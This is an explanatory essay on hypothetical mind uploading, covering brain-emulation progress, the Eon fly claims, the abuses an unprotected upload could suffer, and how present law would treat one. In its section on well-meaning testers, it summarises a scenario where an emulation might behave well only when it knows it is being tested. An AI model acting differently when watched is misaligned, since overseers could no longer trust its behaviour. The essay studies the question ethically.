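# How uploaded and copied minds could be exploited without legal protection, and what would protect them

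## What an uploaded or copied mind would be

Mind uploading is a hypothetical technology that would scan a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working model of it. If the model behaved as the brain would, it would have that person's memories, habits and attachments. Writers on the subject call such a mind an upload, the scanned person the original, and whoever controls the computer the host. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious. Nobody has made an upload of a human being, so every claim about how uploads would live or be treated is conditional on a technology that may never exist.

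Uploading a mind raises legal questions because the host could copy, edit, pause or delete the upload by giving commands to a computer. No employer or jailer has such powers over a person with a body. The law would determine whether the host was free to use them.

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. The victim may agree to the bargain and even gain from it, as a drowning man does when a boatman charges him his house for a rescue. Slavery is narrower. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines it as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises the powers of ownership, such as selling, lending or disposing of them. A badly paid worker who can leave may be exploited without being a slave. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Most legal systems treat companies as legal persons but not animals,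 even though animals have minds and companies don't. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. An upload could have moral status even if the law treated it only as a file on someone's server.

### From a brain to a running model

The proposed method is whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, and a simulation as a model that matches the outputs in any other way. Much of what companies and newspapers call uploading is simulation by these definitions.

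The work would begin with recordings of neurons firing in the living brain, because a wiring diagram does not show how strongly or quickly each cell responds. After death, technicians would preserve the tissue with chemicals and cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick. They would photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software would line up the images and trace every neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes (proofreading). The result would be a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which.

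Modellers would next give each neuron in the map a set of equations. The simplest model, the "integrate-and-fire" neuron, adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models track the flow of ions across the cell's membrane. Where recordings exist, the modellers would tune the equations until the model fires as the living brain did. Finally, the model would need a robotic or virtual body. Without one, it would have nothing to sense or move, and nobody could check whether it behaved like the original.

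Slicing destroys the brain, and scanners that leave a person unharmed cannot pick out single neurons, let alone synapses. With present methods, the first human uploads would therefore probably come from people who had already died or who died in order to be uploaded. No living original could speak for the upload or dispute its claim to the person's name and property. The upload might also lack the person's last memories, because fixation preserves the brain's structure but may lose memories still held only as electrical activity.

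### What follows from being a file

Once a mind's state is stored, the host could copy it, back it up and restore it like any other file. The host could start a second instance, or a thousand, from the same stored state. Each copy would begin with the same memories and diverge from the others as their experiences differed. If a running upload were lost, the host could restart it from a backup, which is a stored state that nobody is running, but the restarted upload would remember nothing that had happened since the backup was made. The host could also restore an earlier state on purpose, with the same loss of memory.

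An upload's speed would depend on its hardware. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took ten hours. On fast enough machines, an upload would run faster than a biological brain and could live through weeks while the person hosting it slept.

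Size does not look like much of an obstacle to copying either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of working memory. If human neurons needed no more than that, the 86 billion in a brain would fill roughly 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which large data centres already store and move. A faithful model might need far more, since nobody yet knows how much detail it would have to include.

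### Replicas, digital twins and clones

A digital replica imitates someone's voice, looks or conversation from recordings and text, with no model of their brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would most likely invent something. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it could not. A diary holds far too little information to specify its writer's brain. At least one mobile app invites users to upload their consciousness by typing in thoughts and memories, but it can only give them a replica. The interests most plainly at stake with a replica are those of the person imitated and their family.

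The term "digital twin" causes similar confusion. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports on a medical study that used personal brain models of 6,986 people. Each model has 90 connected regions, which researchers adjusted until its simulated signals resembled that person's scans. Such a twin may help explain dementia, but it doesn't contain the person's memories.

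A biological clone would share the original's genes but none of their memories. It would in effect be an identical twin born years later, growing up from infancy, and would be a legal person from birth like any other child. An upload would have the original's memories but not their body, and because it would never be born, it would not become a legal person in the way a clone would.

### Maps and costs in late 2026

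Researchers have completed connectomes only for small animals. They have mapped the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, about ten times. The adult fruit fly's brain has 139,255 neurons (Barrientos, *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*) and some 50 million connections. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human reconstruction is also about a cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues calculate is 0.00007% of the brain. People had fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons identified in it.

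The expected cost of going further has dropped steeply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. Asimov Press now puts the whole job at about $100 million over five years. Nearly all of the difference lies in the proofreading, and the essay credits three advances:

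- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to about twenty times its size with a polymer, so that light microscopes can do work that used to need electron microscopes.
- Protein barcodes from E11 Bio, a non-profit organisation, make each neuron light up in its own colour, which makes neurons far easier to tell apart.
- PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, proofreads traced neurons automatically with very high accuracy.

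The new figure is a projection by an enthusiast for the field, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. But costs have clearly fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per reconstructed neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

A brain map is still some way from being enough to recreate a mind. No one can yet work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and no team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish individual cells and spikes.

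### The fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Some of the press took this at face value, and Barrientos wrote that the fly walked "without AI training".

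The company's own technical account is more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes an assembly of parts that other scientists had mostly published already. The brain is a network of about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, wired according to the fly connectome. The body is a separate model with 87 joints, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The brain model does not control the legs directly. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body. The model uses a few of these to set such things as direction and speed, and controllers already trained to imitate walking flies move the legs, so the phrase "without AI training" is inaccurate. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly a given neuron affects turning. The visual system is running, but Eon calls its activity "somewhat decorative" because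 it hardly influences what the fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. Eon warns against reading the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered with a deliberately absurd model, described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Her team connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the link between them by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The virtual fly walked even though worms have no legs, so walking is poor evidence that the brain driving a virtual fly works like a fly's.

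Eon's fly may be less similar to Brunton's than it looks. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its pieces, but Eon describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. In the public reviews of Brunton's paper, *The digital sphinx*, one reviewer calls Eon's talk of "brain uploading" deceptive and points out that the company released no paper or code. The same reviewer criticises Brunton's team for skipping the obvious check of shuffling the worm's wiring to see whether the fly still walked. Another notes that worms crawl by rhythmic activity and that walking also needs a rhythm, so the worm network may really have helped the fly walk.

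These complaints about the sphinx are fair, but they don't support the claim that a fly was uploaded. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had advised against announcing an upload without very good evidence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes evidence that would have supported the claim, including the pattern of activity by which a real fly keeps track of its heading. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, the model's walking is a simulation, while its grooming and feeding come closest to emulation because signals through the mapped circuits trigger them.

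### The distance to a human upload

A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The Fudan model had as many neurons as a human brain, but its makers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's own brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Computing power may be a smaller barrier than measuring one living brain well enough to know what to put into the model. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick argues this, as The Brighter Side of News reports in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

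The newest large project, Stanford University's Digital Brain Project, aims to build a predictive model of the brain rather than a copy of anyone. It launched on 2 November 2026 and plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Nine days after the launch, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants, according to Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026). The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) gives the resolution of its MRI scans as millimetres, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex holds thousands of neurons. The institute hopes the model will infer finer activity than the scanners record, but presents this as a hypothesis. If the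 project succeeds, doctors could use the model to predict how brains respond to treatment, but it would not be a particular person running on a computer.

A human upload is not close. Researchers have mapped less than a millionth of one human brain at the necessary resolution, do not know which biological details an emulation can leave out, and have not yet convincingly emulated a fly. Asimov Press, which is optimistic, expects a human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal.

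Preservation is the one step that customers can already buy. Nectome, an American company, fixes the brain with chemicals and then cools it for storage. In 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* reported Nectome's first trial on a human brain, that of an elderly woman who had been dead for two and a half hours. Nectome now says preservation must start within twelve minutes of death, so it ties the service to scheduled, medically assisted dying. Its team has since preserved a pig's brain with neurons and synapses intact in fine detail, though Future Timeline (2026) notes that this result comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

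The company is selling places in advance, and its post *Less Dead* notes that buyers can transfer them. *Nectome all that I know*, by a customer who bought two places, reports that prices started at $20,000 until the end of April 2026, a nominal discount of 92%, partly because of severe uncertainty about whether the business would succeed. Several hundred people worldwide have chosen some form of preservation and thousands more have signed up, according to epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026). There is still no evidence that anyone can recover a memory from a preserved brain. If that ever changed, the people in storage would have been dead for years or decades, and whoever then held their brains would have what they needed to upload them.

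## What someone holding an unprotected copy could do to it

A host would have the same control over an upload that an administrator has over the files on a computer. The host could read, copy or edit the upload's stored state, and could pause the upload, change its speed, reset it to an earlier point or delete it. The upload could not prevent any of this and often would not notice it.

The UN General Assembly's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) lists what such a person could lose. It is a statement of principle rather than a treaty, and its first article covers "all human beings", so an upload might have no claim under it. The table pairs each power with the rights a human being would lose through the same abuse, whether or not an upload could claim them.

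| Power | What an abusive host could do | Rights lost (article) |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search memories; log everything the upload sees and says | Privacy (12) |
| Copy | Sell duplicates; make them work unpaid; question one in secret | Freedom from slavery (4); fair pay (23) |
| Edit | Cause pain directly; remove the wish to leave | Freedom from torture (5); freedom of thought (18) |
| Control surroundings | Confine the upload or cut off its senses | Freedom of movement (13); freedom from torture (5) |
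| Pause | Shelve the upload for years without a hearing | Liberty (3); freedom from arbitrary detention (9) |
| Reset | Erase the memory of abuse; cancel time off | Legal remedy (8); rest and leisure (24) |
| Speed up | Turn hours of isolation or work into years | Freedom from cruel treatment (5); limits on working hours (24) |
| Delete | End the upload's life to save money | Life (3) |

The Council of Europe's *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (unofficial summary)* titles Article 6 "Right to Recognition as a Person before the Law". An upload without that recognition could not go to court over the loss of any other right in the declaration.

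### Reading and copying

Everything an upload saw, heard or said would pass through the host's machine, so the host could log it all. Private thoughts might be harder to read. Robin Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* compares uploading to moving a program onto a new computer without understanding how the program works. A host in that position would have a complete record of someone's memories but would not know how to find a particular one.

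The host could get around this difficulty by starting a second copy and questioning it. That copy would know the original's passwords, debts and love affairs. An interrogator could threaten it, flatter it or tell it that another copy had already confessed. If nothing worked, he could delete it and use what he had learned on a fresh copy that didn't know his methods. Hanson points out that torturing an upload need leave no direct physical evidence. Once the host had deleted the copy, there would be no witness either. The answers might still be false, since people in pain will say whatever they think will end it. Comparing several copies' answers would be only a partial check, because copies with the same memories might tell the same lies.

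The host could also use a copy to put pressure on other people. In Greg Egan's 1995 short story "A Kidnapping", hackers hold a digital copy of a man's wife for ransom while the wife herself is safe. She has never had a brain scan, and the hackers built the copy from her husband's memories of her, but he still pays. A blackmailer with a real scan would have more leverage.

A host could put copies to forced labour with little preparation, because they would start with the original's training. With the file of one good contract lawyer, a host could run a hundred copies the same day and pay none of them, though writers disagree about whether forcing copies to work would benefit the host. Selling people would also be easier than it was for slave traders, because a host could sell one copy and keep another. According to the introduction to the *Slavery Convention* in the United Nations' legal library,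 the 1926 definition of slavery recurs in substance in a 1956 treaty and in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. Exercising any one of the powers of ownership over a person meets that definition, so even a host who only lent copies out would be practising slavery if a copy counted as a person.

### Editing a mind and its surroundings

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine someone running a simulated world with conscious inhabitants and holding "godlike powers" over it. That person could adjust an inhabitant's psychology directly, cause disasters, bring back the dead or return the whole world to a save point. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that the person would also have the obligations of a god, probably including a duty to prevent needless suffering. Without a law to enforce it, that duty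 would not stop someone who chose to ignore it.

A host would need to understand the brain well to remove a single belief cleanly, but crude trial and error could produce a docile copy without that understanding. Someone with a stored copy could alter some of its connections, run the result, delete it if it was useless and try again. Each failed version might be a damaged person. Researchers would also be tempted to experiment on copies, because two copies of one mind would make an ideal comparison if only one received the injury or experimental treatment.

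An upload would also depend on the host for its body and surroundings. A host could switch off an upload's senses, leaving it in solitary confinement without light, sound or even the feel of its own limbs. Hanson expects that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. A milder host might keep an upload in a pleasant imitation town and let it believe it was free.

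Moving an upload to another host would mean copying its file and deleting the original. If an upload asked to leave, the copy that arrived at the new host would have no way to tell whether the old host had deleted the original. One copy might leave while another, with the same memory of asking to leave, stayed behind.

### Pausing, resetting and deleting

An upload would feel no pain when paused and would notice nothing until it was restarted. It might then learn that thirty years had passed, its children were old and its savings had run out. A host could also leave it paused forever and claim not to have killed anyone.

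Resetting an upload to an earlier saved state would erase everything it had experienced since. Depending on the age of that state, the upload could lose its memories of an afternoon or of an entire marriage. Resetting would also remove a victim's testimony, because an upload reset after torture would sincerely report that nothing had happened. An employer could reset an upload to the same rested state at the start of every working day, so that it never tired and never got a holiday. The employer could also repeat a request, resetting the upload after each refusal, until it agreed.

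Whether deleting an upload would kill it depends partly on whether backups or other copies remain. Anders Sandberg suggests in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that uploads could have "partial deaths", losing only the memories made since their last backup. Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* describes Shriya, a conscious robot who dies in a parachuting accident. A week later, a new Shriya arrives with the memories from a five-month-old backup. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if one being split into five, killing one of the five ten minutes later would seem less tragic than killing someone unique. They add that an artificial person with a thousand years ahead of her might have more to lose than a human of eighty.

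These cases are reassuring only if somebody restarts the backup. Without legal protection, the host would make that decision and would also have to pay to run the upload. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a conscious robot that costs $10 a month to maintain. Its owner decides he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. They liken him to parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old child so they can afford a boat.

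### A weekend at a thousand times human speed

Running an upload faster than human speed would make any of these abuses last longer for it, including accidental ones. Suppose a technician accidentally leaves an upload running in an empty virtual room for 48 hours over a weekend. At 1,000 times human speed, the upload would spend 2,000 days, or nearly five and a half years, alone. United Nations rules for prisons forbid solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row, a limit the upload would pass in under 22 minutes. If it called for help and somebody answered a minute later, it would have waited almost 17 hours.

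No existing computer could run a human brain model at close to this speed. At the pace of the Fudan simulation, the upload would experience only 24 minutes over the same weekend. Hanson's essay sketches uploads that run about 260 times faster than people, on computers with molecule-sized moving parts that nobody has built. At that speed, the upload would experience about 17 months.

A host who wanted more work done could run a copy faster or start more copies. Over a weekend, a thousand copies at natural speed would do as much work as one copy at a thousand times that speed, but each would lose two days of life to it instead of the five years the single copy would lose.

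### The theft of a scan

Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who got hold of a single copy of an upload could turn it into millions of hidden slaves, forced to work under torture. Twenty doublings would turn one copy into more than a million. Hardware would limit how many could run at once, since each would need its own computing power and electricity, and a thief might struggle to hide so many machines. Stealing the file could also be slow. If a human mind filled 1.3 petabytes, the low end of the estimate from mouse neurons, sending it over a ten-gigabit connection would take about twelve days. An employee with a few dozen large hard drives might find it easier to carry the file out of the building.

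Recovering a stolen mind file would not undo the theft, because the thief could have kept other copies and no search could prove that he hadn't. The victim could not make the stolen information useless, as a bank customer does by changing a password, because nobody can change their childhood or whom they love. If uploads have moral status, the police could not simply wipe the running copies they found either, because each would by then be a separate person with an interest in staying alive. A thief could even store the file until the original had died and nobody was left to object.

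Hanson expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about such misuse. They might prefer physical bodies with "skulls" that self-destruct if anyone breaks in, and refuse to travel as data without strong encryption. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risks seem to depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

Mass copying might not require theft. *Lena*, a short story by the British programmer Sam Hughes (qntm), is written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain image of a human upload, made in 2031. In the story, courts rule that the biological original has no legal right to restrict the image's use, so anyone may copy it. People value it because it is a compliant worker when it first starts up, although it falls short in other respects. The title refers to a photograph of a model that image-processing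 researchers copied for decades as a standard test picture. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what courts would decide, but it shows how a ruling about who controls a file could do more harm than theft of the file.

### How vulnerable an upload would be

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, measures this kind of exposure with a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if three things are true:

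- B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish.
- B can get it only from A.
- A is free to withhold it.

An upload without legal protection would need computing time to go on living, could get it only from the host, and could not make the host supply it. Chomanski also treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. Someone is less vulnerable if several independent people can supply what they need, if the need is less important, or if conditions limit the supplier's freedom to refuse. Most employees can look for another job, live on savings for a while and sue over unpaid wages. An unprotected upload would be close to maximally vulnerable on all three counts.

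Chomanski quotes Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) on how exposed an upload would be. Anyone with access to the system could erase or change it, its survival would depend on hardware it might not control, and others could copy it without its knowledge. Secret copying does not fit Vrousalis's definition well, because the copier withholds nothing the upload needs, unless being left alone counts as a need. A choice of hosts would make an upload less dependent on any one of them, but any host it had used might still hold a copy.

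Chomanski suggests that the closest human comparison is a very small child, who also depends on others for survival. Children outgrow this dependence, but an upload with an adult mind might remain dependent for its whole existence. Adults sometimes trust others with their lives, for instance when they board a plane, but they choose to do so and the flight ends. An upload could not have agreed to anything before it existed, and whether the original could agree on its behalf is a separate dispute.

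Chomanski thinks creating such a person is sometimes permissible. He imagines a genie who offers a man named Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant an indestructible device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill it at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires. It would be wrong in a world of selfish people who enjoy cruelty, where no institution would help the child because its officials would be cruel too. Real people fall somewhere in between, so on this view the answer depends on how we can expect them to behave when they hold such power.

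### What well-meaning testers might do

Good motives might not be enough to protect a copy. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional non-profit, OpenMind, that sets out in 2080 to solve humanity's worst problems with brain emulations. Safety rules require it to check that its first human emulation, Emma, is aligned, meaning that her goals match human values. Its engineers place her in staged situations, and whenever she makes an undesirable choice, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. One stage lasts about ten million years in Emma's experience and just under two calendar years. OpenMind then tests copies of her in groups for about ten billion more subjective years before releasing her for general use.

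Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind would plausibly wrong Emma in ten ways:

- Creation: the company makes her for its own purposes while foreseeing the harm it will do her.
- Destruction: it deletes many distinct Emmas, including early ones too confused to threaten anyone.
- Suffering: engineers attach fear and stress to unwanted thoughts, and put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold.
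- Deception: they let her believe that she has escaped, because she might behave well only when she knows it is a test.
- Brainwashing: they remove beliefs that conflict with the company's aims, such as the belief that humans should not dominate AI systems.
- Surveillance: they monitor her thoughts constantly, usually without her knowledge.
- Exploitation: she works without pay, and if she is happy to do so it is because the engineers shaped her that way.
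- Confinement: they hold her in secure facilities although she has done nothing wrong.
- Stunting: they limit her abilities, including her ability to change her own values.
- Disenfranchisement: she cannot vote, own property or choose to make binding contracts, although society's rules apply to her.

OpenMind would have to avoid or justify all ten wrongs. It would then face what Bradley and Saad call a meta-challenge, which is to show that it was not wronging Emma in some further way, perhaps through a kind of suffering that humans cannot undergo or even imagine. Bradley and Saad argue that ordinary safety techniques could easily lead to each of the ten wrongs. They do not present the story as a forecast or claim that ethical testing is impossible or even unlikely.

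Bradley and Saad doubt that the company would, in practice, make up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure, since most shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had good lives. They also doubt that pleasure could make up for the harm in principle. They borrow an example from Schwitzgebel, in which someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague cannot excuse the theft by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. Pleasure for the finished Emma would also not help the versions that the company had already deleted.

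OpenMind builds Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not strictly an upload, and at first she can hardly think. An upload of one person would already have a settled character, so testers would have less reason to train its values, but they would still have to get it working. Hanson expects that "proto-uploads" with faults in important details, such as the way hormones regulate emotion, would mostly go mad or attempt suicide. A team could probably find such faults only by repeatedly running the model, watching what went wrong and correcting it. Each failed version might be someone who remembered volunteering for the scan and woke up in terror.

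## How present law would treat an upload

No court has ruled on an upload, so lawyers would have to argue from rules written for corpses, computer files, customers and animals. Suppose a Californian named Nora, a widow with two grown children, pays a company to scan her brain and run her as an upload. She dies during the scan. Months later, a program starts up on the company's servers, remembers signing the contract and believes it is Nora. Most of its legal claims would depend on whether a judge counted it as a person.

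### Death, the estate and the brain

The company would first have to avoid a homicide charge. In 1992 a California appeal court ruled against Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour who wanted his head frozen before the tumour destroyed his mind. The judges found no constitutional right to help in dying, so anyone who froze him alive risked prosecution. California has since legalised assisted dying for terminally ill adults, but patients must take the drug themselves. A technician who killed Nora with fixative would still commit a crime, even with her consent. A careful company would accept only terminally ill customers and have them take the drug as the procedure began.

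California, like most states, counts people as dead once their breathing and circulation, or their whole brain, have irreversibly stopped working. Either test is enough, and Nora would meet the first because her heart would have stopped for good. The upload's lawyer could not change this by arguing that her brain functions had moved to a server rather than stopped. A doctor would sign a death certificate, and her house and savings would go to her children or whoever else her will named. No existing rule would leave an upload with the original's fortune and debts. Muzyka (2013) points out in *The Right to be Uploaded* that the upload would keep both, leaving nothing to inherit, if the law regarded it as the same person as the original.

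Nora could not leave the upload money directly, because only a legal person can receive a gift under a will. She could try a trust instead. Californian courts enforce trusts for the care of pets and other domestic animals, but an upload would not qualify. With most other trusts that have no legal beneficiary, the trustee may carry out the trust for at most 21 years. The upload could not sue a trustee who stopped paying for its computing time.

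American law does not treat a corpse as ordinary property, but adults can donate their bodies to research, and relatives generally cannot cancel the gift. In 2010 an Iowa appeal court applied this rule to Orville Richardson, who had arranged for the cryonics organisation Alcor to freeze his head. His brother and sister buried him instead, and the court ordered them to let Alcor dig him up. If Nora had donated her brain properly, her children probably could not get it back.

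### The scan file and the contract

The file would most likely belong to the company that made it. In 1990 California's Supreme Court ruled that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the cells his doctors had taken from his body and developed into a valuable cell line. He could, however, sue them for not telling him about their plans. Nora would have known the company's plans and agreed to them, so her estate would have a weaker case than Moore's.

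Privacy law would do little to protect the upload. California's privacy act has covered "neural data" since 2025, but the term means measurements of activity in a consumer's nervous system, and most of the scan would be a map of dead tissue. Federal rules keep medical records confidential for 50 years after death, but they bind only health-care providers, insurers and their contractors. Nora's executor, not the upload, would exercise her rights under those rules.

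European law would treat an upload similarly. In *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, a master's thesis on Finnish law, Kauppi (2021) finds that only the EU's data protection regulation would govern an upload directly. If the scan leaves the original alive, Kauppi concludes, the original could use the upload as a tool to make contracts that need no physical signature or witnesses. The contracts would bind the original, and the upload would have no rights under them. The EU regulation does not apply to information about the dead, so even its protection could end when the original dies.

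Nora's executor might be able to have the upload shut down. Most states, including California, have adopted some version of a model law that lets an executor ask an online service to close a dead customer's account. The law's definition of an account seems broad enough to include hosting an upload. The company's own terms might also end the account at death. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, reports that online platforms often use such clauses and that the clauses also bind heirs, though courts might find some of them unfair. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2018 that a dead girl's parents had inherited her contract with Facebook. The same reasoning would give Nora's children control of the account that contained the upload.

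In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin examine a contract from the television comedy *Upload*. Nathan, a dying man, accepts a company's terms of service on a hospital trolley. His girlfriend controls his account, so she decides what he buys, wears and eats, and could have him deleted. He has signed a contract of adhesion, which a customer can accept or refuse but not negotiate. Californian courts will refuse to enforce such a contract only if its terms are also overly harsh or one-sided. Marinotti and Lubin argue that judges who do not see uploads as persons will not strike down terms for treating an upload harshly. Nathan also could not sue the company for breaking its own promises.

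Nora's position might be slightly better than Nathan's. Californian judges assess a contract's fairness as of when it was made, and Nora was then a living person with rights. If she had paid for a century of computing time under a contract that let the company delete the upload whenever it liked, the deletion term might be unfair to her, and her executor could sue. But the executor would be acting for the heirs, so winning would probably get them a refund rather than keep the upload running. The upload could not sue as the contract's intended beneficiary, because only a legal person can do that.

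Marinotti and Lubin also expect the host to own whatever uploads create. They cite a Shenzhen court that gave Tencent the rights to articles written by its AI system. An American court might instead decide that nobody owned such works, because US copyright requires a human author and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that an AI system cannot be one. In that case, if an upload wrote a novel, the host could sell it without paying the upload, but so could anyone else who had a copy.

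Even if the upload managed to complain to a court that the company was making it work without pay and had deleted two of its copies, a judge could dismiss the case without hearing any evidence. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed a claim brought on behalf of Naruto, a macaque that had taken photographs of itself. The judges accepted that the Constitution did not stop an animal from suing, but ruled that the Copyright Act does not let animals sue. The upload would have the same difficulty with laws on wages, assault and false imprisonment, which protect people.

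### Why the word "person" matters so much

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) sets out two theories of what a legal person is. Under the orthodox theory, which is dominant, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person. Under the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties, such as having basic rights or being liable for harm. Neither theory requires a human body. In a 1972 abortion case, New York's highest court held that legal personality was "not a question of biological or ‘natural’ correspondence". The court rejected the argument that a fetus was a legal person merely because it was biologically human, and left the legislature to decide whether it should be one. By the same reasoning, an upload could be a legal person without a body, but thinking like a human would not be enough to make it one.

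The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution looks more promising. It bans slavery and involuntary servitude, applies to private employers as well as governments, and does not contain the word "person". But in 2012 a federal judge in San Diego ruled that it protects only humans, and dismissed a lawsuit that the campaign group PETA had brought against SeaWorld on behalf of five captive orcas. He relied on an 1873 Supreme Court opinion that the word "involuntary" could apply only to human beings. He also pointed to the amendment's exception for punishing convicted criminals, since only people can be convicted of crimes.

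An upload could answer both points better than an orca could. It would understand what forced labour was, could refuse to do it, and could be tried for a crime. The judges of 1873 had no reason to think about any workers except humans and animals, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Still, the upload would be asking a judge to follow the reasons behind both opinions over their plain wording, and many judges would be reluctant to do that.

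The 1926 Slavery Convention uses the word "person" for the victim of slavery. This cannot mean a legal person, because slave-owning societies treated slaves largely as property, and the definition would have excluded the people it was meant to protect. The equally authoritative French text uses *individu* ("individual"). An upload would therefore not need legal personality to come under the convention. It would still have to persuade a court that it was the kind of being the drafters meant, and they had only humans in mind.

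The right to recognition as a person before the law has a similar limit. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, gives that right to "everyone", and governments may not suspend it even in an emergency. But the covenant's preamble derives its rights from the dignity of the "human person". The Senate also declared that no one could rely on the covenant's main articles in American courts without further legislation.

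Habeas corpus, a court order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner, has helped people whom others treated as property. In 1772 it freed James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner was holding him on a ship in the Thames. Lawyers have since tried to use it for animals. A New York court rejected a chimpanzee's claim in 2014 because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. In 2016 an Argentine judge ordered the release of a chimpanzee named Cecilia to a sanctuary. New York's highest court ruled five to two in 2022 against freeing Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, holding that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. Colorado's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim for five elephants in 2025. An upload could bear legal duties, so it could get past the 2014 ruling, but it would have to convince a court that it was human to get past the ruling on Happy.

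### Whether a court could call an upload a human being

The best argument for the upload compares the server it runs on to an artificial body part. A woman with an artificial heart is still a human being, and Muzyka argues that the same would be true of someone with artificial parts in her brain. On this view, a server that did the work of the whole brain would also be a prosthesis, and the upload would be a severely disabled human being who needed a machine to live. The upload could also point out that human rights protect people's ability to think, suffer and make plans, all of which it could do if it were conscious.

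The company's lawyer would reply that a patient with an artificial heart still has a living human body. Nora's body is dead, and the upload has no cells, no DNA and no birth. A federal law of 2002 provides that "human being" in federal statutes includes every member of *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. The word "includes" leaves room for others, but the example shows how lawmakers understand the term. Copies would make the prosthesis argument even harder to accept, because if the company started a hundred of them, a judge who had accepted that the first was Nora would also have to decide who the other 99 were.

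The upload would also have trouble paying for its case. Muzyka jokes that anyone who could afford to be uploaded could afford lawyers to prove that the box contained a human being. But Nora's money would now belong to her children, who would lose it if the upload persuaded a court that it was Nora. A charity might pay instead, as campaign groups have paid for court cases on behalf of elephants.

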